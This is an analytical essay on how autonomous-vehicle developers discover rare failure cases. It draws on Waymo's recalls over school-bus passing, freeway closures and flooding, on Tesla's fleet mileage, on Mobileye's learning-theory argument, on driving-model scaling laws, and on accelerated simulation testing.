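The first six rows are based on Waymo's filings, and the last two on press accounts of the filings, mainly *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Eight recalls are too few to show whether discovery is slowing. Four came in the first 150 million miles and four in the next 200 million. At a constant rate, the first stretch would average between three and four. Under a power law with a = 0.5, where discovery slows markedly, it would average about five, but would still have four or fewer more than a quarter of the time.

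The number of vehicles in each recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet. In each of the first six filings, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles covered had the defect, because they all ran the affected software.

A recall's filing date can trail the discovery of the problem by years, so plotting recalls against mileage makes some discoveries look much later than they were. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. The earliest happened in December 2022, before Waymo announced its first million driverless miles, and the recall came about 80 million miles later. Waymo had already identified the problem and was working on updates when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, but the release that greatly reduced these collisions did not reach the whole fleet until that December.

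The first two recalls fit the usual idea of an edge case. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix that was driving straight along a turning lane while pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's software may have mispredicted how a vehicle towed that way would move.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the utility-pole collision required four conditions at once: the pole stood within the road where the map showed no hard edge, the perception software gave it a low damage score, it lay in the vehicle's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would have avoided. None of these conditions is unusual by itself.

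School buses and roadworks are much more common, but they still matter in the search for new failures, because a fleet with a long driving record can start to fail in common situations when its software or routes change.

Recalls are also a small, selected sample of the problems a company finds. Waymo's Safety Board decides which problems warrant a recall, and engineers presumably fix many others without a filing. Federal investigators opened inquiries after a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but none of the eight recalls concerns that collision.

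### School buses

Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software update in August 2025. The software already had features for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how it predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a vehicle that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo had more than 100 million driverless miles by then, but those miles could not have revealed the fault because the update introduced it.

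The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September and knows of 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. At 2 million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A million-mile test of the new release, on the same mix of roads and hours, would have had about a 44% chance of ending without a citation. A test during the summer holidays could have run far longer without one. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

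Local counts were higher. Austin's school district reported 19 illegal passes in a letter to NHTSA, including one in which a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Education Week (2026) reported that cameras on the buses recorded the Austin violations. A district without cameras might have noticed far fewer. NHTSA opened its investigation after a single media report from Atlanta, reasoning from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

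Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the earliest cases date from May, the August release cannot explain them. That would mean vehicles were passing school buses for more than one reason, and a single fix might not address every cause.

Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon while engineers worked on the problem, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo declined. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment, as Wilkins recounts in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. Waymo's chief safety officer,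 Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had already made the vehicles better than human drivers around school buses.

But the district told NHTSA of five more violations in November, after Waymo had reported making software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those may have involved vehicles still waiting for the update, but CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the district's 20th case came after the fix was complete. By late January the count had reached 23, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, had opened its own inquiry.

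In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a remedy had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is good evidence of improvement, because the fleet drove roughly 80 million miles in that time, excluding the summer holidays, and would have received more than 60 citations at the autumn 2025 rate. Some violations may still have occurred, since a citation requires somebody to record the violation and act on it. The November 2025 update also seems to have fixed only part of the problem, because citations continued for several months afterward.

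### Freeway closures

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In April 2026, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

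Waymo suspended freeway driving after the May incidents. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the vehicle when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures more reliably. In August it expanded its service area in California.

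Press accounts of the later recall list no closed-lane incidents between the June restart and October, then eight between 1 October and 6 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three vehicles entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November alone. Waymo restricted its freeway operations on 6 November to keep vehicles away from closed lanes, but three more drove into a coned-off work area on 9 November, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

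The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It had no final remedy when it filed the November recall.

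The autumn incidents count as a new edge-case type if the June fix worked for some lane closures but not others, because the closures would then belong to at least two types. If the software missed the same kind of closure for the same reason as before, the incidents repeated a known type. Tiền Phong's account gives some support to there being more than one type, since it mentions lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles.

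The ban also followed an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo vehicle tried to pass police cars conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police drive slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the software detected that the vehicle might be in a construction zone. The police on Interstate 280 were holding traffic while debris was cleared, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), so the improvement may not have applied.

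The hand-signal recall involved a similarly narrow gap. The software could recognise an officer's signal but did not reliably keep obeying it once the officer was out of sight. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo vehicle stopped correctly for an officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. It moved off and hit another vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished installing an update on 6 November.

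Hogan expects Waymo to meet and solve many more such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". That is drive-fail-fix with paying passengers.

### One event, many vehicles

The 13 vehicles that entered construction zones in April and May did so on three days: one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Independent encounters would hardly ever cluster like this. Vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, and several can reach it before anyone intervenes. Counting the three days is therefore a better way to estimate how often the situation arises than counting the 13 vehicles.

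The towed pickup is an even clearer case. The tow truck kept going after the first collision, and a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup several minutes later.

Vehicles can also get in one another's way. In April 2024 a Waymo vehicle in San Francisco pulled over in a coned-off area, and other vehicles, some with human drivers, followed it into the closed road. Six Waymo vehicles got stuck near a freeway ramp, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first vehicle's only other way out was the freeway, which Waymo did not let its vehicles use without a human driver at the time. Staff cleared the lanes within 30 minutes.

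A citywide disruption can affect many vehicles at once. Waymo's robotaxis shut down during the San Francisco power outage of December 2025, and CBS News also mentions traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Test miles driven one vehicle at a time reveal little about such events. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vehicle stops at a dead traffic light and needs two minutes of help from a remote assistant. On an ordinary day this delay is small and would look harmless in a long test record. But if a blackout leaves 300 vehicles needing help at once and 30 assistants are on duty, the last vehicles wait 18 minutes and may block the road in the meantime.

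### New roads, cities and seasons

Discovery slows only while the vehicle, the roads and the conditions stay much the same. Waymo's freeway service shows what happens when they change. Suppose that a fleet on city streets meets a new type of edge case once per 50 million miles, and that on freeways, where it has little experience, it meets one every 2 million miles. If it moves a tenth of its driving to freeways, the combined rate is

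0.9/50 + 0.1/2 = 0.068 new types per million miles

or one per 15 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet goes from one discovery every three months to one every four weeks, although its performance on city streets is as good as before. The rate then falls again as engineers fix the common freeway problems, until the company adds another kind of road.

Weather has a similar effect, because millions of dry miles would do little to expose a weakness in handling floodwater. On 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo vehicle detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and carried on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo responded the same day by keeping its vehicles off higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its vehicles were entering flooded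 streets, CBS News reports.

Keeping vehicles out of a dangerous situation is a sensible interim measure, but it doesn't fix the fault. It also reduces the fleet's experience of that situation, so a period without incidents under such restrictions is weak evidence that the vehicles could drive safely without them.

A Waymo spokesperson linked the recalls to expansion, calling the two November filings standard steps "as we scale to more complex driving environments", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. By then the company was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas but had offered freeway rides in only five, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its remaining expansion will probably bring further jumps in the discovery rate.

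### A low crash rate alongside new failures

The recalls do not show that Waymo's vehicles crash often. Potter reports that Waymo, using its own figures, claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. In 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrian injuries. NPR noted at the time that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

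Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more vehicles on the road, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

A crash rate can stay low while new failures keep appearing, partly because many of those failures cause no crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the 11 closed-lane incidents, but so few incidents are weak evidence of how dangerous a closed lane is. By the reasoning behind the 3/m limit, 11 incidents without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per incident. The limit would be higher if several vehicles entered the same closure together, because their outcomes would not be independent.

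Even a fault that injures people may barely change a fleet's average injury rate. US drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, according to the figure Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet with 82% fewer would cause about 14. If an undiscovered fault added one more injury per 100 million miles, the fleet's rate would still be 81% lower than that of human drivers. In a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, that fault would injure about two people a year.

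The average also covers very different roads. The 11 closed-lane incidents average about one per 2 million miles for the whole fleet. If a tenth of those miles were on freeways, the rate there was about one per 200,000 miles. California's ban reflected this difference by applying only to freeways, and Waymo continued its service on surface streets.

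## Whether billions of customer miles escape the slowdown

By November 2026, customers of the carmaker Tesla had driven 18 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software switched on. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would take about 86 years to cover that distance. Even if each new type of edge case takes more miles to meet, a fleet the size of Tesla's shortens the wait. But a type that turns up once per 100 billion miles still takes about 100 billion miles to meet, and Tesla then has to notice it and teach the next version of the software to handle it.

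### The case for scale

Tesla's customers buy the cars, pay for the electricity and supervise the driving, so an extra mile costs the company very little. A developer with its own test fleet pays for the vehicles and usually for safety drivers as well. Customers also drive in places and at hours that test planners would be unlikely to choose. Software in the car can pick out unusual moments and upload only those, so the company doesn't have to store or watch recordings of every drive.

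Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports about 6 million supervised miles driven with the software in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025. Tesla's public counter passed 18 billion miles in late November 2026, including 7.17 billion in cities, according to Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. The latest billion took a little over three weeks, or about 45 million miles a day.

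At that pace, the discovery model gives encouraging results. In Koopman's world A, where each type of surprise turns up once per 100 million miles, the fleet would have a 95% chance of meeting any given type within a week. In world B, where each type turns up once per 100 billion miles, Tesla's customers would need just over four years to drive enough miles to halve the surprise rate, compared with 330 years or more for Waymo's fleet.

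On 8 January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has "a super long tail of complexity", as Pplware's *Elon Musk afirma* (2026) reports. He was replying to Paul Beisel, a former engineer at Apple and the carmaker Rivian, who thought it naive to expect Tesla's rivals to catch up quickly through simulation and limited road exposure. Musk had earlier estimated that regulatory approval worldwide would require 6 billion miles.

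### After 10 billion miles

Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles on 4 May 2026, according to Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), but its driverless service was still very small. Compton's *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026) reports that in July the company's head of AI claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". By the 3/m rule, that record is consistent with up to one notable incident per 127,000 miles, and smaller crashes may have been left out as not "notable". Sina Auto counts 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 miles by Tesla's Austin robotaxis up to February, roughly four times the human rate, though a safety monitor must have been on board for many of those miles.

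Tesla's robotaxis reached 1 million unsupervised miles in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla's robotaxi counter passed 6 million on 24 November, and on 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised driving. The 6 million and 10 million figures probably don't cover the same kind of miles. Adding 4 million miles in eight days would take 500,000 miles a day, which is about eight times the average pace since September and nearly 400 miles a day for each of the fleet's roughly 1,300 vehicles.

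Most of those vehicles operate in Texas and Florida. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, runs only inside fixed areas. Yet on 3 December Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", Ehsan reports in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (2026).

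The limited service is consistent with Musk's January estimate, because he said only that the data was needed, not that it would be enough. But the counter does not measure training data. Tesla's cars report their trip mileage and driving mode when they park, and the total covers every version of the software. An uneventful motorway mile counts whether or not any of its data reaches a training set.

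### How a fleet mile becomes a find

A trigger is a rule or a small model that selects which moments to keep. Suppose a mattress lies in the road and the driver swerves round it. Software in the car flags the moment, perhaps because the driver took over, braked hard or left the software's planned path. The car saves a short clip and uploads it. People or a larger model then label the mattress and where the car could safely have gone. Engineers add the clip and any similar ones they can find to the training data, retrain the model and test it on mattress clips they left out of that data.

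Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has automated much of the later work. It receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, according to its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). Its tool Meteor starts from a failure and proposes a cause. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), an essay for the company, gives the example of a model that misses people whose head or legs are hidden. Meteor searches recorded driving for scenes such as "torso visible, no legs" and runs the model on them. If the model does significantly worse there than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes the clips on for training.

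Sorting the uploads gets harder as the fleet grows. Suppose a trigger fires needlessly once per 1,000 miles. At 45 million miles a day, it would produce 45,000 useless clips daily. An edge case that occurs once per billion miles would appear about every 22 days, and its single clip would be mixed in with about a million useless ones.

Triggers also miss things. If a trigger catches a share s of a type's arrivals, the chance that the type is still unfound after m miles rises from e^(−λm) to

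P(type i still unfound) = e^(−sλᵢm)

A type of edge case that occurs once per billion miles on average should occur about 18 times in 18 billion miles. A trigger that caught every occurrence would almost certainly have found it. A trigger that caught a tenth of them would have a 17% chance of missing the type entirely, and one that caught a hundredth would have an 84% chance. If the trigger never fires for that type, driving more miles won't help find it.

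A customer car can pass an edge case without uploading it when its system is confidently wrong. A perception model that misses a low, dark object produces no uncertain detection to trigger an upload. If the driver brakes, the takeover can trigger one instead. But if the object lies just outside the car's path, nobody reacts and the car uploads nothing.

The software can also do the right thing for the wrong reason. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention models that stop or go based on what surrounding drivers do, not on the actual cause. While there are other cars to copy, such a model's choices will usually match its own driver's, so a trigger based on disagreement will not fire. Meteor has a similar weakness because it starts from failures on training data, which show up only if the labels are right.

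### Mobileye's argument about the tail

Even when the right clips reach the training set, a model may learn slowly from them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) give two reasons in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. A driver can often do several sensible things at a junction, but the recording shows only one of them. Each rare case also appears only a few times.

The analysis uses a small neural network that learns from one example at a time. In 90% of the examples, the scene is common and has two equally correct answers, and chance decides which one the recording shows. Each of these examples pushes the network towards one answer, even after it has learned that both are correct. The pushes average zero, but their sum drifts like a random walk and disturbs what the network has learned about rare scenes.

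Suppose that a rare case makes up a share p of the examples. After T examples, the network has seen it about pT times, and each sighting pushes the network in the right direction. The accumulated noise is about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the network's input. Dividing one by the other gives

Signal-to-noise ratio ≈ pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network can learn the rare case reliably only once this ratio reaches about 1, which requires

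T ≈ 1/(d·p²)

A case that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many examples to learn. With d = 1,000, a case that makes up one in a million examples takes about a billion examples to learn, 1,000 of which show the case. A case that makes up one in ten million takes 100 billion, 10,000 of which show it.

To describe the whole tail, they assume a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common case has a probability proportional to i^(−β). The error then falls as

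Error ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

With β = 2, the exponent is −1/4. With β = 1.25, a heavier tail, it is −0.1, so halving the error takes about 1,000 times the data and cutting it a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times. They say large language models improve about this slowly. In *Driving The Long Tail*, they calculate that a ten-thousandfold cut, the kind of improvement they think safe driving needs, would take 10⁴⁰ times the data at the same exponent.

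These numbers depend on how much learning one rare case helps a network handle another. In the proof, the correct answers for the rare cases can be independent and random, so learning one does not help with the next. A real network may generalise better, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks would do even worse than their simple one.

The argument is also weaker against data collected with triggers than against ordinary driving data. In the formula, p is the case's share of the training data, which can be much higher than its share of the road. If engineers collect enough clips to raise a case from one example in a million to one in a thousand, the number of examples needed falls by a factor of a million. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves list mining rare events from large fleets among the methods that help. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that raw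 mileage is enough, but it doesn't rule out success with a large fleet and good triggers.

Mobileye also has a rival method to sell. It published both essays on the day it unveiled Meteor and Genario, a tool that generates synthetic driving scenes. Neither essay measures how much these tools reduce failures.

### Measured scaling laws for driving models

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how real driving models improve with more data. They trained 84 models for Waymo, using a data set of 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The data covered 5.6 million miles, which Tesla's customers drive in about three hours. The models predicted how the Waymo vehicle and other road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

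The models' error fell roughly as a power of the computing used for training, but a power law that levels off at a constant fitted significantly better. The researchers could not tell whether the constant reflects real unpredictability in traffic or the limits of their data and of what the models could perceive. They also found that the best amount of data grows as computing to the power 0.44 and the best model size as computing to the power 0.63, so ten times the computing calls for about 2.8 times the data and 4.3 times the model size. These exponents describe how to divide a computing budget between data and model size, not how fast the error falls, so they cannot be used to calculate how much data would halve the error.

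A study at the chip maker NVIDIA did fit a curve for data alone. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving to train models that predict a car's path over the next three seconds from camera images. If the error after 16 hours counts as 1, the error after x hours is

Error = 0.543 + 1.358x^(−0.396)

The constant in the formula keeps the error from ever falling to half its starting level. Halving just the part of the error above the constant takes about 5.8 times as much data (2^(1/0.396)). Little of that part remains by 8,192 hours. The researchers estimate that a further 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000, and 5% about 273,000. No amount of data would bring a 7% improvement under the formula.

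That floor applies to one small model, and a larger image network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours. Forecasts from the smaller data sets were also too optimistic. A curve fitted to the results up to 2,048 hours predicted that about 4,800 hours would be enough for an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

Neither study measured rare cases separately. Waymo's researchers split their results by type of road user, and NVIDIA's by manoeuvre. Performance on lane changes, which made up 3% of the NVIDIA data, improved more slowly than performance on lane keeping, but a lane change is still routine driving. The closest evidence comes from a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, which used 4 million recorded demonstrations from 23 kinds of scenario. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the Zheng study showed that adding rare scenarios works better than adding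 random ones, which supports using triggers.

The benefit of more data also depends on the training method. Most of these models learn only from the driver's actions. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) finds that performance scales differently with data when a model also learns to predict how the scene will develop, which gives it more to learn from each recording.

A model that predicts better does not always drive better. Naumann and colleagues tested their models in two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road increased with up to 256 hours of training data, then levelled off at about one kilometre, although the prediction error kept falling. By contrast, Baniodeh and colleagues found that their larger models failed in fewer simulated scenarios, where failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the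 human driver.

### Two curves that are easy to confuse

Musk's phrase "10 billion miles of training data" conflates a discovery curve, which shows how many new edge-case types a fleet finds per mile, with a scaling law, which shows how a model's error falls with more training data.

Mobileye's theoretical model allows a direct comparison. After m miles, a fleet has usually met the types that arrive more than about once in that distance. After T examples, the network has learned only the cases with a probability above about 1/√(dT). Because of that square root, a given improvement takes the square of the increase that discovery needs:

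| β (lower means a heavier tail) | Increase in mileage for a tenfold cut in the rate of new situations | Increase in training data for a tenfold cut in error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

The middle column shows the earlier power law for discovery, with a = 1/β. If the model is right, a fleet can encounter a type of edge case many times before its software learns from ordinary driving how to handle it.

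A model's average error can also fall because it follows lanes more accurately, even if new types of edge case keep turning up as often as before. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road and facing traffic. This scene is so rare that a system could fail every time it met one with almost no effect on its average error.

### What a larger fleet changes

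Customer miles cost the company little and cover more kinds of places. Ehsan reports that Tesla's third-quarter filing listed nine EU countries that had approved the supervised software. Wider coverage matters because a fleet that never leaves Texas will never encounter a situation that occurs only on snowy mountain roads. But the variety probably grows more slowly than the mileage, since many customers repeat the same journeys.

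A larger fleet does not reduce the mileage needed to encounter a type of edge case of a given rarity. For a type that occurs once per 100 billion miles, a fleet must still drive about 300 billion miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it. Tesla's customers would take about 18 years to drive that far at their November 2026 pace. In world B, 18 billion miles with perfect triggers would uncover about 16,500 of the 100,000 types. If engineers fixed all the types uncovered, the average distance between surprises would grow only from 1 million to 1.2 million miles.

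Repairs would also have to keep up with the driving. Halving the surprise rate in world B means fixing 50,000 types. Engineers would need to make about 33 successful fixes a day to finish in the roughly four years the driving takes, unless each fix covered many types.

Some problems rarely show up in supervised miles. A customer whose car gets stuck can drive it out, while an empty robotaxi may block the road until someone helps it remotely. For problems like this, Tesla's useful data is limited to its few million driverless miles.

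## Searching by simulation and coping with what was not found

Even a fleet the size of Tesla's would take years to meet many of the rarest types of edge case. A developer can try to find them sooner by creating dangerous situations in a simulator. It can also accept that some types will stay unfound, and build a vehicle that detects unfamiliar situations, slows down or stops, and calls a person for help. Simulation can measure the risk from a known danger thousands of times faster than ordinary driving, but how well it finds dangers nobody has thought of is much less clear. Calling for help could work however rare the edge case is, as long as the vehicle detects that it needs help.

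### Accelerated evaluation

Carmakers speed up rust tests by exposing a car to concentrated salt and mud on a test track, then calculating how it would have aged in normal use. *From the Lab to the Street* (Zhao and Peng, 2017) describes a similar method for crashes, developed at the University of Michigan. Engineers start with recordings of ordinary driving and keep only the encounters in which another driver could endanger the automated vehicle. They model that driver's behaviour as a set of probabilities, make the dangerous moves more likely and run many simulated encounters. They then weight the results to estimate how the vehicle would perform in everyday traffic.

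Statisticians call this importance sampling. If a situation x has probability P(x) in real traffic and Q(x) in the test, each crash in that situation counts as P(x)/Q(x) of a crash. Over n tests,

Estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum of P(x)/Q(x) over all tests that end in a crash

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cut-in in 10,000 is very tight, and that the software crashes in 1% of tight cut-ins and in no others. Its true crash rate is then one per million cut-ins. A simulator that copies natural traffic would need 100 million cut-ins to produce about 100 crashes. If engineers make half of the cut-ins tight, a run of 20,000 includes 10,000 tight ones and also produces about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the natural share of tight cut-ins divided by their share in the test, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is therefore 100 × 0.0002/20,000, or one per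 million. The accelerated test needs one five-thousandth as many cut-ins to produce this estimate.

The saving depends on knowing where the danger lies. Suppose the software has a second, unsuspected fault that causes a crash in one of every 100,000 ordinary cut-ins. The true crash rate is now 11 per million. But the run includes only 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, so there is a 90% chance that the second fault never appears and the estimate stays at about one per million. By the 3/m rule, 10,000 ordinary cut-ins without a crash are consistent with a crash rate of up to 300 per million. If the engineers had made every cut-in tight, the second fault could not have appeared.

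*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, which assesses industrial safety, recommends drawing some tests from normal operating conditions for this kind of reason. It also warns that the resulting limit on the failure rate holds only if the simulator is realistic enough and the assumed frequencies are right.

Zhao and Peng claim that accelerated evaluation reduces the necessary testing by a factor of 300 to 100,000. They base this on two situations, in which the automated vehicle follows another car or a car cuts in ahead of it. They left snow, fog, hand gestures and jaywalking pedestrians for later work.

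### Training simulated drivers to cause crashes

In heavier traffic, a crash may depend on what several drivers do over many seconds, and nearly all the possible combinations are harmless. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presented a way to train simulated drivers to pick out the dangerous ones. The method worked on whole journeys of up to 25 kilometres and at a busy roundabout, an advance on earlier methods, which mostly handled short encounters with a few vehicles.

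Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, with a reward for the desired result. It works poorly for crashes because almost all the training data is uneventful driving. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the moments when no crash was likely to follow soon, and joined the rest together. One example of a moment worth keeping, according to Mcity, the university's vehicle-testing centre, is when another driver runs a red light. In one comparison, the researchers discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on what remained learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

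During a test, the surrounding vehicles mostly drive normally, but a selected one occasionally makes a dangerous move. Only crashes involving the vehicle under test counted as failures. In 400-metre tests on a simulated two-lane highway, that vehicle crashed about once in 6.3 million tests in natural traffic and once in 310 among the trained drivers. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment.

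Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in natural traffic, or about 47 million simulated miles. With the trained drivers it took about 91,000 tests, or 23,000 miles, a reduction of 2,100 times. The reduction at the roundabout was similar, at 2,370 times. Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times across all their experiments.

The trained drivers made crashes about 20,000 times more frequent, but testing became only 2,100 times faster because the crashes had unequal weights. A few heavily weighted crashes can shift the estimate, so it took about 290 crashes to match the precision of 30 in natural traffic.

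The researchers also drove a real Lincoln through virtual traffic on two test tracks. Since the other vehicles existed only in the simulator, these runs presumably revealed little about whether the car's sensors would recognise an unusual vehicle.

### A stopping test for simulated cut-ins

A simulated search also needs a rule for when to stop. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its search for dangerous cut-ins. Three numbers define each test: the starting gap between the vehicles, the other car's speed and the time it takes to change lanes. A test counts as hazardous if it scores above 0.8 on a risk scale where 1 means a collision.

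The search concentrates on combinations near the boundary between safe and hazardous. Meanwhile, a neural network learns from some of the results and predicts the others, which are held back for checking. The search stops when the held-back results cover at least 80% of a grid of possible combinations and the predictions score at least 0.9 on a measure that penalises missed hazards more than false alarms.

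The search met both conditions after 2,750 tests. The prediction score had passed 0.9 several times before then, but the results did not yet cover enough of the grid. To check this stopping rule, Wu and colleagues simulated all 27,000 combinations of 30 values for each of the three numbers, and found that stopping any earlier would have left the hazards poorly mapped.

The hazardous tests formed a single cluster. In the two hazardous tests that differed most from each other, the vehicle made the same mistake of starting to brake only when the other car had almost finished changing lanes. If one fix would cover the whole cluster, the 2,750 tests had found one type of edge case.

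Such a rule gets harder to meet as the tests vary more parameters. With ten values for each parameter, three parameters give 1,000 combinations and ten parameters give 10 billion. Even a completed search covers only the situations that its parameters can describe, so a search over gap, speed and lane-change time would not include a mattress falling off the other car.

### Simulators that generate new scenes

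A simulated search can find only the edge cases that its model of traffic, weather and sensors can produce. Developers hope to widen that range with generative simulators, in which a neural network produces the scene and the sensor data.

Waymo announced a simulator based on Genie 3 on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo (2026) explains that it adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos, to produce laser-sensor data as well as camera images. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road users or replay a recorded drive along a different route. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo vehicle's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's simulated examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

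Since much of the model's knowledge comes from outside the fleet, it can simulate situations that no Waymo vehicle has met. Waymo's announcement does not name a failure that appeared first in simulation and later on the road, which would be good evidence that the model finds new types of edge case. The announcement does show a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. About ten weeks later, a Waymo vehicle drove on into water on a flooded road, which led to one of the recalls. Being able to simulate a flood was evidently not enough to prevent that failure. Waymo may not have tested its software on a similar flood, or the software may have coped in simulation but not on the road.

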